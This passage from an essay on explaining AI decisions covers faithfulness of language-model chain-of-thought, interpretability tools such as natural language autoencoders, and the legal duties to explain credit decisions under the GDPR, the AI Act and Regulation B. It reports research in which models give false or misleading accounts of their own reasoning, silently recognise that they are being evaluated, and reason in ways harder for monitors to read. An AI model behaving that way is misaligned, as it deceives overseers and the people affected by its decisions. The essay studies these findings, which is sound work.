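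No single test detects all three mechanisms, so a high disclosure rate leaves two of them unexamined. Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none had reported results for a full set of tests.

### Models' accounts of their own methods

People also ask models afterwards how they arrived at an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others calculated more exactly. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

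The schoolbook method does give 95, so in ISO/IEC's terms the description is a correct justification, but it is not the rationale. The training data contains many descriptions of carrying the one and presumably none of this network's lookup table. The explanation draws on general knowledge of how such sums are done, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people.

Reports like this can be wrong about the method and still help someone predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much they help. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. They made each prediction once without the explanation and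 once with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

Normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The score measures the gain in predictors' accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain, so an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% scores 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer.

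GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, gave one such reason in a dilemma where a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle was enough to justify the first answer, but it cannot have been the reason the model gave that answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

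This example involves gender, but most misleading explanations do not seem to hide a social bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

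They also ran a version of the comparison between participants and observers, replacing each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better for all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence that the models have some access to their own workings. But the other model's explanation produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what these explanations convey is apparently what any competent observer would have guessed from the answer.

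Prompts meant to improve a model's explanations can make them less faithful to its behaviour. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models which edits to a text would change their answer. In one prompt, they told the models to pick out the words that served as evidence before editing them. The explanations were closer to those that people gave and changed less of the text, but they were less faithful. A company that tuned its prompts until the explanations looked sensible could also make them less faithful without noticing.

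Training may work better. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards reasoning that lets another model predict how the first would answer if a cue, such as the user's opinion, were removed from the prompt. After this training, a model argued for "yes", stated that it was deferring to the user's opinion, and answered "no". Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that the improvement was 35 percentage points in tests with planted cues but only 2 on more general questions. They used a much wider range of examples to train models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. This training carried over to new kinds of prompts, including ones with planted hints. Training the models to give explanations in their own words had mixed results.

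### Reports on current models

Most of these figures come from models that companies have since replaced. Evidence on the newest models comes mainly from the companies' own reports, which Davies and Bearman collected. Many of these reports concern *monitorability*, or how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect what a model is doing. Monitorability depends on how faithful and how readable the chain of thought is.

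In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. OpenAI also suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios, and that it had much more control over what appears in its chain of thought than its predecessors. A model would probably need that control to hide its reasoning on purpose, though having it does not make the text unfaithful. Google DeepMind described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of past models, but still legible and informative. Anthropic's automated audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

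The three companies use different tests, so these reports cannot show whose model is most faithful. Outsiders mostly cannot repeat the tests because they lack access to the raw chains of thought.

### Three objections to the hint tests

Defenders of chains of thought reply that leaving something out is not the same as saying something false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), by Zaman and Srivastava, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint may lead the model to examine option C first. If the steps it then writes produce the answer, the text is incomplete but describes a calculation that took place. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not put every internal calculation into words, and that hint tests can overstate the problem.

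How much an omission matters depends on what was left out. Hint tests count only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. If a language model refused a loan it would otherwise have approved because of a remark in the prompt, the applicant would most want to know about that remark. Some failures are false statements rather than omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models produced statements such as "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures was also a false statement.

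Another objection is that hints are artificial. Few real prompts contain a note with the answer, and Mayne and colleagues add that more capable models increasingly ignore such notes, which leaves few cases for a test that counts only changed answers. The objection is a good reason not to treat a disclosure rate as a measure of how often the reasoning in everyday answers is unfaithful.

The problem also appears outside artificial tests. Karvonen and colleagues searched for unexpected behaviour in a large set of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In reasoning models, they found unfaithful chains of thought that nobody had set out to provoke. Much as in the stockings experiment, one chain of thought gave a show's fame as the reason for choosing it, when its position in a list had driven the choice.

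The most important objection is that models need to write out their reasoning for some tasks but not others. A hint that states the answer needs no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything down. But a standard network does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so when a long calculation exceeds that limit, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. If the hint gives the answer only as the result of a ten-step sum, a model that has to write out the sum will show that it is using the hint. Davies and Bearman cite a study by Emmons and colleagues whose title gives the finding: *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

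This objection is largely right, and it suggests that readers should trust a chain of thought more for a difficult proof than for a quick judgement. It is less reassuring for decisions about people. A model can probably judge a loan file with four adverse factors without writing anything, so it may not need its written reasons to reach a decision. Scaffolding is also a problem, because a model can need the extra words even if they don't describe its calculation.

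The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought.

### Looking inside the model

If less of a model's reasoning appears in its text, researchers can examine the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. Lindsey gives this as a reason such work has become more urgent. It can expose mismatches between the stated and actual reasoning that nobody could find by reading the text. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model's written working looked like an ordinary derivation and included an intermediate value of 0.8, but analysis of the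 network's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8.

That kind of analysis takes a lot of work for each case, so researchers have looked for quicker methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, so the description has to carry information about what the network was representing.

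Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model represented its situation as an evaluation, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers used other methods to confirm the cases they report. A company that relied only on the written reasoning might have treated the model's good behaviour in a test as evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

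A description translated from a model's activations can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a description could contain an invented detail and still allow a close reconstruction of the activation. Even an accurate description shows only that the network represented something, not that it used it to produce its output. A credit model's activations might represent the applicant's neighbourhood because the address is in the file, even if the neighbourhood did not affect the decision.

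Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's activations help identify the causes of its behaviour. They gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three such tools, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the thing the edit would change, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

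The tools can still be useful despite this result. Both models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the agents could only read activations, not alter them to see what happened. In earlier studies, similar tools helped agents discover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activity into text as a basis for monitoring its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can give researchers grounds to suspect that a stated reason is incomplete, but researchers cannot yet use them to confirm that it was the reason that operated.

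Testing a suspicion about what drove a model's answer usually requires an experiment. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misdescribed the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two parameters called "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. A full investigation like this costs about one or two dollars. A lender could test a language model that judges loan files in the same way, by running a file 30 times with the neighbourhood included and 30 times with it deleted. The difficulty is knowing what to delete. A description of the model's activations may suggest a factor that its written reasons leave out.

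## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

A lender may not have to tell an applicant everything it knows about why its model rejected them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that computers make about people, and the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk uses of AI. In the United States, a 1976 amendment to credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The standards for an adequate explanation differ between these laws, so a letter that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

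### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone and that affects them significantly, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

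This list of safeguards doesn't include an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't themselves create obligations, so legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Sceptics could argue that the legislators had considered such a right and left it out of the binding text.

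Supporters could point to Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. But "logic" might mean only a general description of the system, the same for every applicant, rather than the reasons for one applicant's result.

### A refused phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of this dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, rated her as not creditworthy.

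Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told CK. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the score was produced.

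The company sent nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough to comply. CK challenged the council's decision in court. The Vienna court noticed that the information she had received showed her credit standing as very good, although the actual profile had led to a refusal. It appointed an expert, who recommended that the company disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

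Dun & Bradstreet had not itself refused the contract, but the CJEU had ruled in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains that this applies if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make or end a contract. A scoring company therefore can't avoid the duty to explain on the grounds that its client made the final decision.

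### The procedure actually applied

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Based on the law's purpose, the court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the safeguards in Article 22 would lose much of their value without an explanation.

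The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. In ISO/IEC's terms, it must give a rationale rather than a justification. CK's case illustrates the difference, because equal weighting sounded simple and sensible but apparently had not produced the refusal. If the Vienna court confirmed the discrepancy, the company would have to explain how it had arrived at the real profile.

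The CJEU held that a decision-maker does not meet its duty to explain by disclosing the algorithm, whether as a complex formula or as a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A bank that sent an applicant the 1,649 weights of the Wells Fargo network would not meet the duty, even though those weights determine every prediction. The bank also could not argue that the network is too complicated to explain, because the Court ruled that complexity does not remove the duty.

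For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept information about how far changing the person's data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier.

A single counterfactual might still explain too little. The judgment also requires that people can understand which of their personal data the company used, and the Court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". A lender could correctly tell the declined loan applicant that lower utilisation and no recent inquiries would have led to approval, but this would leave out the delinquency and the short credit history, both of which raised the score. The lender could fill the gap by listing the data it used or by giving several counterfactuals.

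### Trade secrets and checking

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because a national law can't decide the outcome of this weighing in advance.

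The procedure allows an official to examine, on the applicant's behalf, a model that the applicant cannot see. It gives applicants less than the Vienna court's expert wanted. The court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify that the decision was really based on it, and the CJEU's answer includes no such requirement. On the accuracy of her personal data, the CJEU referred to a different part of Article 15, which lets people obtain the data itself. An applicant can therefore check whether the utilisation figure is right, but will usually need an authority or a court to find out whether the lender has described its model truthfully.

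### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR's safeguards are weakest when a person takes part in the decision. If a loan officer seriously considers a file and the lender's own model is only one influence, the lender can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The AI Act covers such cases and divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 13 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and the arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A bank that buys a credit model would receive these instructions, but its applicants would not. The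 article does not require the model to be interpretable in ISO/IEC's sense, and the phrase "where applicable" allows for systems that can provide little explanatory information.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that makes a decision about them based on a high-risk AI system's output. The deployer must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, but not systems for critical infrastructure. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

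The elements of a decision that must be explained can include an officer's own reasons. If an officer refuses a loan partly because of a model's prediction and partly because the applicant has changed jobs three times, an explanation limited to the model's factors would leave out the officer's concern about the job changes. The applicant also needs to know what part the model played, because asking the officer to reconsider makes sense only if the officer had real discretion.

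Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR largely provides it for fully automated denials, so Article 86 matters most when a person uses a model's output to make the decision. Its wording is less strict than "actually applied", but it requires a meaningful explanation, and an explanation that misdescribes the decision could hardly be meaningful.

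### When Article 86 takes effect

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 13 is in one of these sections, so providers of credit models have until December 2027 to meet it.

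Article 86 is in a different chapter and formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. On the more natural reading, the right therefore has no practical effect until 2 December 2027, because no credit model is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers to Annex III, which already exists, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. Until a court decides, applicants have a stronger legal basis for seeking an explanation under the GDPR.

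According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems that reach the market before the December 2027 date must meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The exemption for older systems seems to extend to deployers, so a bank that kept an old credit model unchanged might avoid Article 86.

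### Principal reasons in American credit law

The US rule is older and narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through *Regulation B*. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating only that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of internal policy is not enough.

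The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of the regulation, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one that seems irrelevant, such as the age of the applicant's car. In the terms used in research on explanations, the rule puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

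Under Regulation B, a lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against an applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The regulation does not set the number of reasons a lender must give, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

The law doesn't prescribe one method for choosing which factors a lender must name. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. It may instead use the average among all applicants, or any method with substantially similar results. The two comparisons can produce different notices. If an applicant's credit utilisation is poor by general standards but typical of people who narrowly passed, a lender using the average among all applicants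 would name it, but one using the average among people who narrowly passed might not.

If a model and a person both assess an application, the lender must give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If the model scores the application as borderline and a loan officer then rejects it, the lender must give reasons from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

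### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex algorithms. It concluded that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. An endnote added that lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate a model, and that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders that use AI can rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons do not match the real ones. Regulation B's commentary already rules out ticking the closest item on the list.

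The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons: the agency wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, it was cutting back enforcement, and it believed nobody had a strong claim to rely on guidance that was generally non-binding. The agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

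The withdrawal did not change what a notice must contain. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the statute and the official interpretation are still in force, and the main argument of the 2022 circular rested on them. The withdrawal did remove an explicit warning to lenders about post-hoc methods. Lenders also have less reason to fear the regulator, since the CFPB announced it would limit enforcement to what the statute requires.

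In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. Its overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists three changes. The rule removed the *effects test*, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Lenders must still give reasons for their decisions. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

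The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October to challenge the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes theirs as the second such case.

### The declined loan under each law

The three laws differ in more than their wording:

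| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Those a computer makes alone, including scores on which others draw strongly | Those based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | Refusals of credit and other adverse actions, whatever the method |
| Who explains | The company responsible for the data processing | The deployer | The lender |
| What the applicant gets | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons |
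| Must it cover how a factor counted? | Yes, in an intelligible form | Probably, for the main elements | No |

Suppose the lender sends the declined applicant a notice listing the two factors with the largest Shapley shares, the delinquency and the recent inquiries. The notice omits utilisation, although correcting the utilisation entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would.

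This notice would probably comply with Regulation B, since both factors it lists are real and the lender may choose its method. But the approved methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a points table, and in this model history and utilisation have no separate scores. A lender that measured each factor by the effect of correcting it would rank those two first, whereas the Shapley method ranks them last. Both methods are defensible extensions of the CFPB's examples, so an applicant could argue that utilisation was a principal reason and that the lender unlawfully left it out.

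The lender could avoid the argument by naming all four factors, which is within the number the CFPB considers helpful. The Wells Fargo network has ten features, so a lender using it would still have to choose which ones to name.

Under the GDPR, the two-factor notice would probably fail if the applicant received nothing else. It omits two of the entries the model used, and an applicant who acted on it would be refused again. It would also be a poor answer under Article 86, because it leaves out the model's role and the largest effect in the calculation.

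A slightly longer letter could probably satisfy all three laws: "A computer model made this decision. Four things in your file counted against you: a delinquency, recent credit inquiries, a short credit history and high use of your available credit. The last two counted only because they occurred together. We would have approved you if you had used less of your available credit and had either no delinquency or no recent inquiries." A real lender would also have to state how much less credit the applicant needed to use.

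### What a credit notice is for

The two-factor notice looks worse when judged by Congress's reasons for requiring notices. The CFPB listed several of these in its first circular, drawing on court decisions and a 1976 Senate report. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions should be less inclined to discriminate. Applicants should be able to correct mistakes and learn how to improve their credit. Congress also expected notices to make the credit market more competitive.

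A notice can discourage discrimination only if it is faithful, since a lender could otherwise give a harmless reason for a biased decision. Even a faithful notice can leave out important factors if it is short. If the model had also scored the applicant's neighbourhood, with a Shapley share of 2.4, that factor would have ranked just below the inquiries and would not have appeared. An applicant also cannot tell from the notice how the lender treated other people with similar files, so detecting discrimination requires comparing many decisions.

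Recent changes have made the information less useful for this purpose. If a notice did reveal that the neighbourhood counted, an applicant relying on the amended Regulation B could no longer argue only that this factor disadvantaged a protected group. They would need evidence that the lender had treated people differently because of their race, for example. In a separate rule of May 2026, the CFPB removed the reasons for denials from the data it collects on small business loans, which will make it harder to compare those lenders' decisions.

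The notice helps an applicant correct an error only if the error is in the delinquency or the inquiries. Correcting a misreported utilisation figure would not be enough for approval, but it would leave the applicant needing only one more improvement instead of two. Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly makes up for the omission of utilisation from the notice. It requires lenders to disclose that they relied on outside information such as a credit report, which may prompt the applicant to check the whole file. In the EU, applicants have a right to obtain their data, which serves the same purpose, but they have to ask for it.

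The notice is least useful as advice, because it directs the applicant away from the problem they could fix soonest. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the goal of advising applicants counts against ranking reasons by Shapley shares. Regulation B requires accurate reasons but leaves open whether they must be the most useful ones.

### Whether a post-hoc explanation is enough

None of the three laws requires the reasons to come from an interpretable model. The CFPB accepts various methods of selecting reasons, Article 86 doesn't mention methods, and the counterfactuals the CJEU suggested are post-hoc explanations.

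The legal risk depends on how faithfully the explanation reflects the model. If the lender has tested a counterfactual on the model that made the decision, the counterfactual is true of that model. Exact Shapley shares are also arithmetically correct, but whether the largest shares are the "principal" reasons is a matter of interpretation. An explanation based on a simplified copy of the model, like the one LIME fits around a single case, may include factors that the real model barely used. A lender that relied on such a copy without checking it could violate both Regulation B and the GDPR, even though the CFPB has withdrawn its endnote on validation.

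Reasons written by a language model are even riskier. Regulation B has one set of rules for scoring systems and another for decisions by a person, and a language model that reads a loan file and recommends a refusal does not fit neatly into either. Both sets require the stated reasons to be factors that actually entered into the decision. The model's chain of thought does not establish that they did, so the lender would have to test the reasons by running altered versions of the file through the model before sending the letter.

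## The argument for using only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

None of the three laws makes a lender use a model that people can read. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, sees this as a weakness, because a company might meet a duty to explain with an explanation that is incomplete or doesn't match its model. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed that gap. Rudin's own remedy is to replace the opaque models, and the argument for it has four steps:

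1. A post-hoc explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it never did, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. Errors in an opaque model are harder to find.
3. For structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as age or income, there is usually an interpretable model of similar accuracy.
4. So nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision where such an interpretable model exists.

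### Whether every explanation is wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and people who receive explanations cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. Even if their outputs closely agree, the models may use different features. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a rule based on race might imitate the model well. A court that told a defendant "the model predicts your arrest because you are black" would be wrong, because the model does not use race.

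This objection is sound against imitation models, such as the one LIME fits around a single case, but it does not show that every statement about an opaque model is false. The counterfactual for the declined loan is exactly true, although it cannot replace the model because it covers only one applicant. Rudin's first step therefore shows only that a short explanation of an opaque model leaves something out.

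The omissions can still matter because, as Rudin points out, the best counterfactual for an applicant is the one they can carry out most easily, and the lender doesn't know which one that is. An applicant who could read the whole model could look for it themselves.

### COMPAS and the Loomis ruling

Rudin's main example of a harmful black box is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that COMPAS uses 137 variables from a questionnaire and produces scores from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the full calculation secret.

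Eric Loomis challenged that secrecy after a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison. COMPAS had rated him high risk on all three of its scales. Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process because he could not contest the accuracy of a calculation he was not allowed to see, and because the program took gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected the challenge in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It found no violation because the sentencing judge had also relied on independent factors, as the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

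The Wisconsin court did require officials to warn judges, when giving them the scores, that the method is secret and that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population (Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*). But the warnings don't give anyone a way to solve these problems. A judge hardly needs a score that agrees with the other evidence, and when the score disagrees, neither the judge nor the defendant can find out why.

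A typing error might explain an unexpected risk score. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 75% of forms with 137 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal histories and low scores in records from Broward County, Florida, but could not determine whether these were errors. A readable formula would have let them recalculate the scores, although it would not have corrected the data. They also mention a case in which such a mistake in a transparent scoring system contributed to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail.

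### What outsiders could infer

Secrecy also left a dispute about race unresolved. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. Part of its evidence was a regression (a statistical model that estimates each factor's separate contribution) in which black defendants received higher scores than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues object that the regression assumed a straight-line relation between age and score. They tested this assumption because Northpointe's documentation describes such a relation. They reasoned that at most ages the data should include someone with the lowest possible value on everything except age. If the relation were straight, the lowest scores at each age would form a line, but they formed a curve. Each extra year lowered the score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021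 after that.

A straight line fitted to such a curve predicts scores that are too low for the youngest defendants. If one racial group includes more young people, its members will seem to score too high for their age, and the difference may appear in the regression as an effect of race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted the curve from the scores, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

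Their reconstruction is also uncertain. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, some of which could be proxies for social class. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. Two teams using largely the same public records thus reached conflicting conclusions, which the company could have resolved by publishing its formula.

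The COMPAS case is strong evidence against secrecy but weaker evidence against opacity. Rudin notes that COMPAS is not a product of machine learning and would apparently be interpretable if Northpointe disclosed it. In ISO/IEC's terms, it is a closed box. Disclosure would have answered Loomis's objection and resolved the dispute about age without requiring a different model.

### The asthma rule

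Medicine offers a better test of whether opacity hides errors. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One of the models was a set of readable rules learned from past cases. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

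The talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains why asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients. They tend to seek help early, and doctors considered them at such high risk that they treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used a prediction of low risk to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home without the care that was keeping them alive.

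The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but the team judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features to give the log-odds. Caruana (2017) argues that the networks had probably learned the asthma pattern too. The team could have removed that pattern, but would not have known what other bad patterns the networks contained. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) presents a later additive model that also predicted lower risks for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. Caruana considers this model correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the usual care, but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

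An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. The patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so the predictions of low risk for asthmatics were accurate. To find the problem, someone had to read the rule and know enough medicine to object to it.

The case does not quite prove that the deployed model must be interpretable, because the team found the error in a model it did not deploy. A hospital could train readable rules solely to search its data for misleading patterns, though it would still face Caruana's worry about patterns that only the network had learned. Post-hoc methods can also find some errors. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the machine used, and accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. Readability also does not guarantee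 that people will notice a fault, as the experiment with apartment prices showed.

### Three rules against 137 variables

The claim that accurate interpretable models usually exist is the easiest part of the argument to test. On the Broward County data, a program called CORELS produced a rule list that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives.

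CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

Other readable models for the same purpose use points. In one, a person released from prison gets a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being aged 18 to 24, and loses a point for being 40 or over. Two other items concern past arrests. Someone aged 22 with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. Each extra point adds 1 to the log-odds. Rudin and colleagues cite studies on several datasets in which simple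 models based only on age and past crimes were as accurate as black-box machine learning.

However, COMPAS is easy to outperform because experts designed it by hand. Reoffending is also hard to predict from any set of features, so using a complicated model can improve accuracy only slightly.

### Additive models, boosted trees and foundation models

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain how it worked. Rudin was part of a team that instead submitted an interpretable additive model. The model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on FICO's data.

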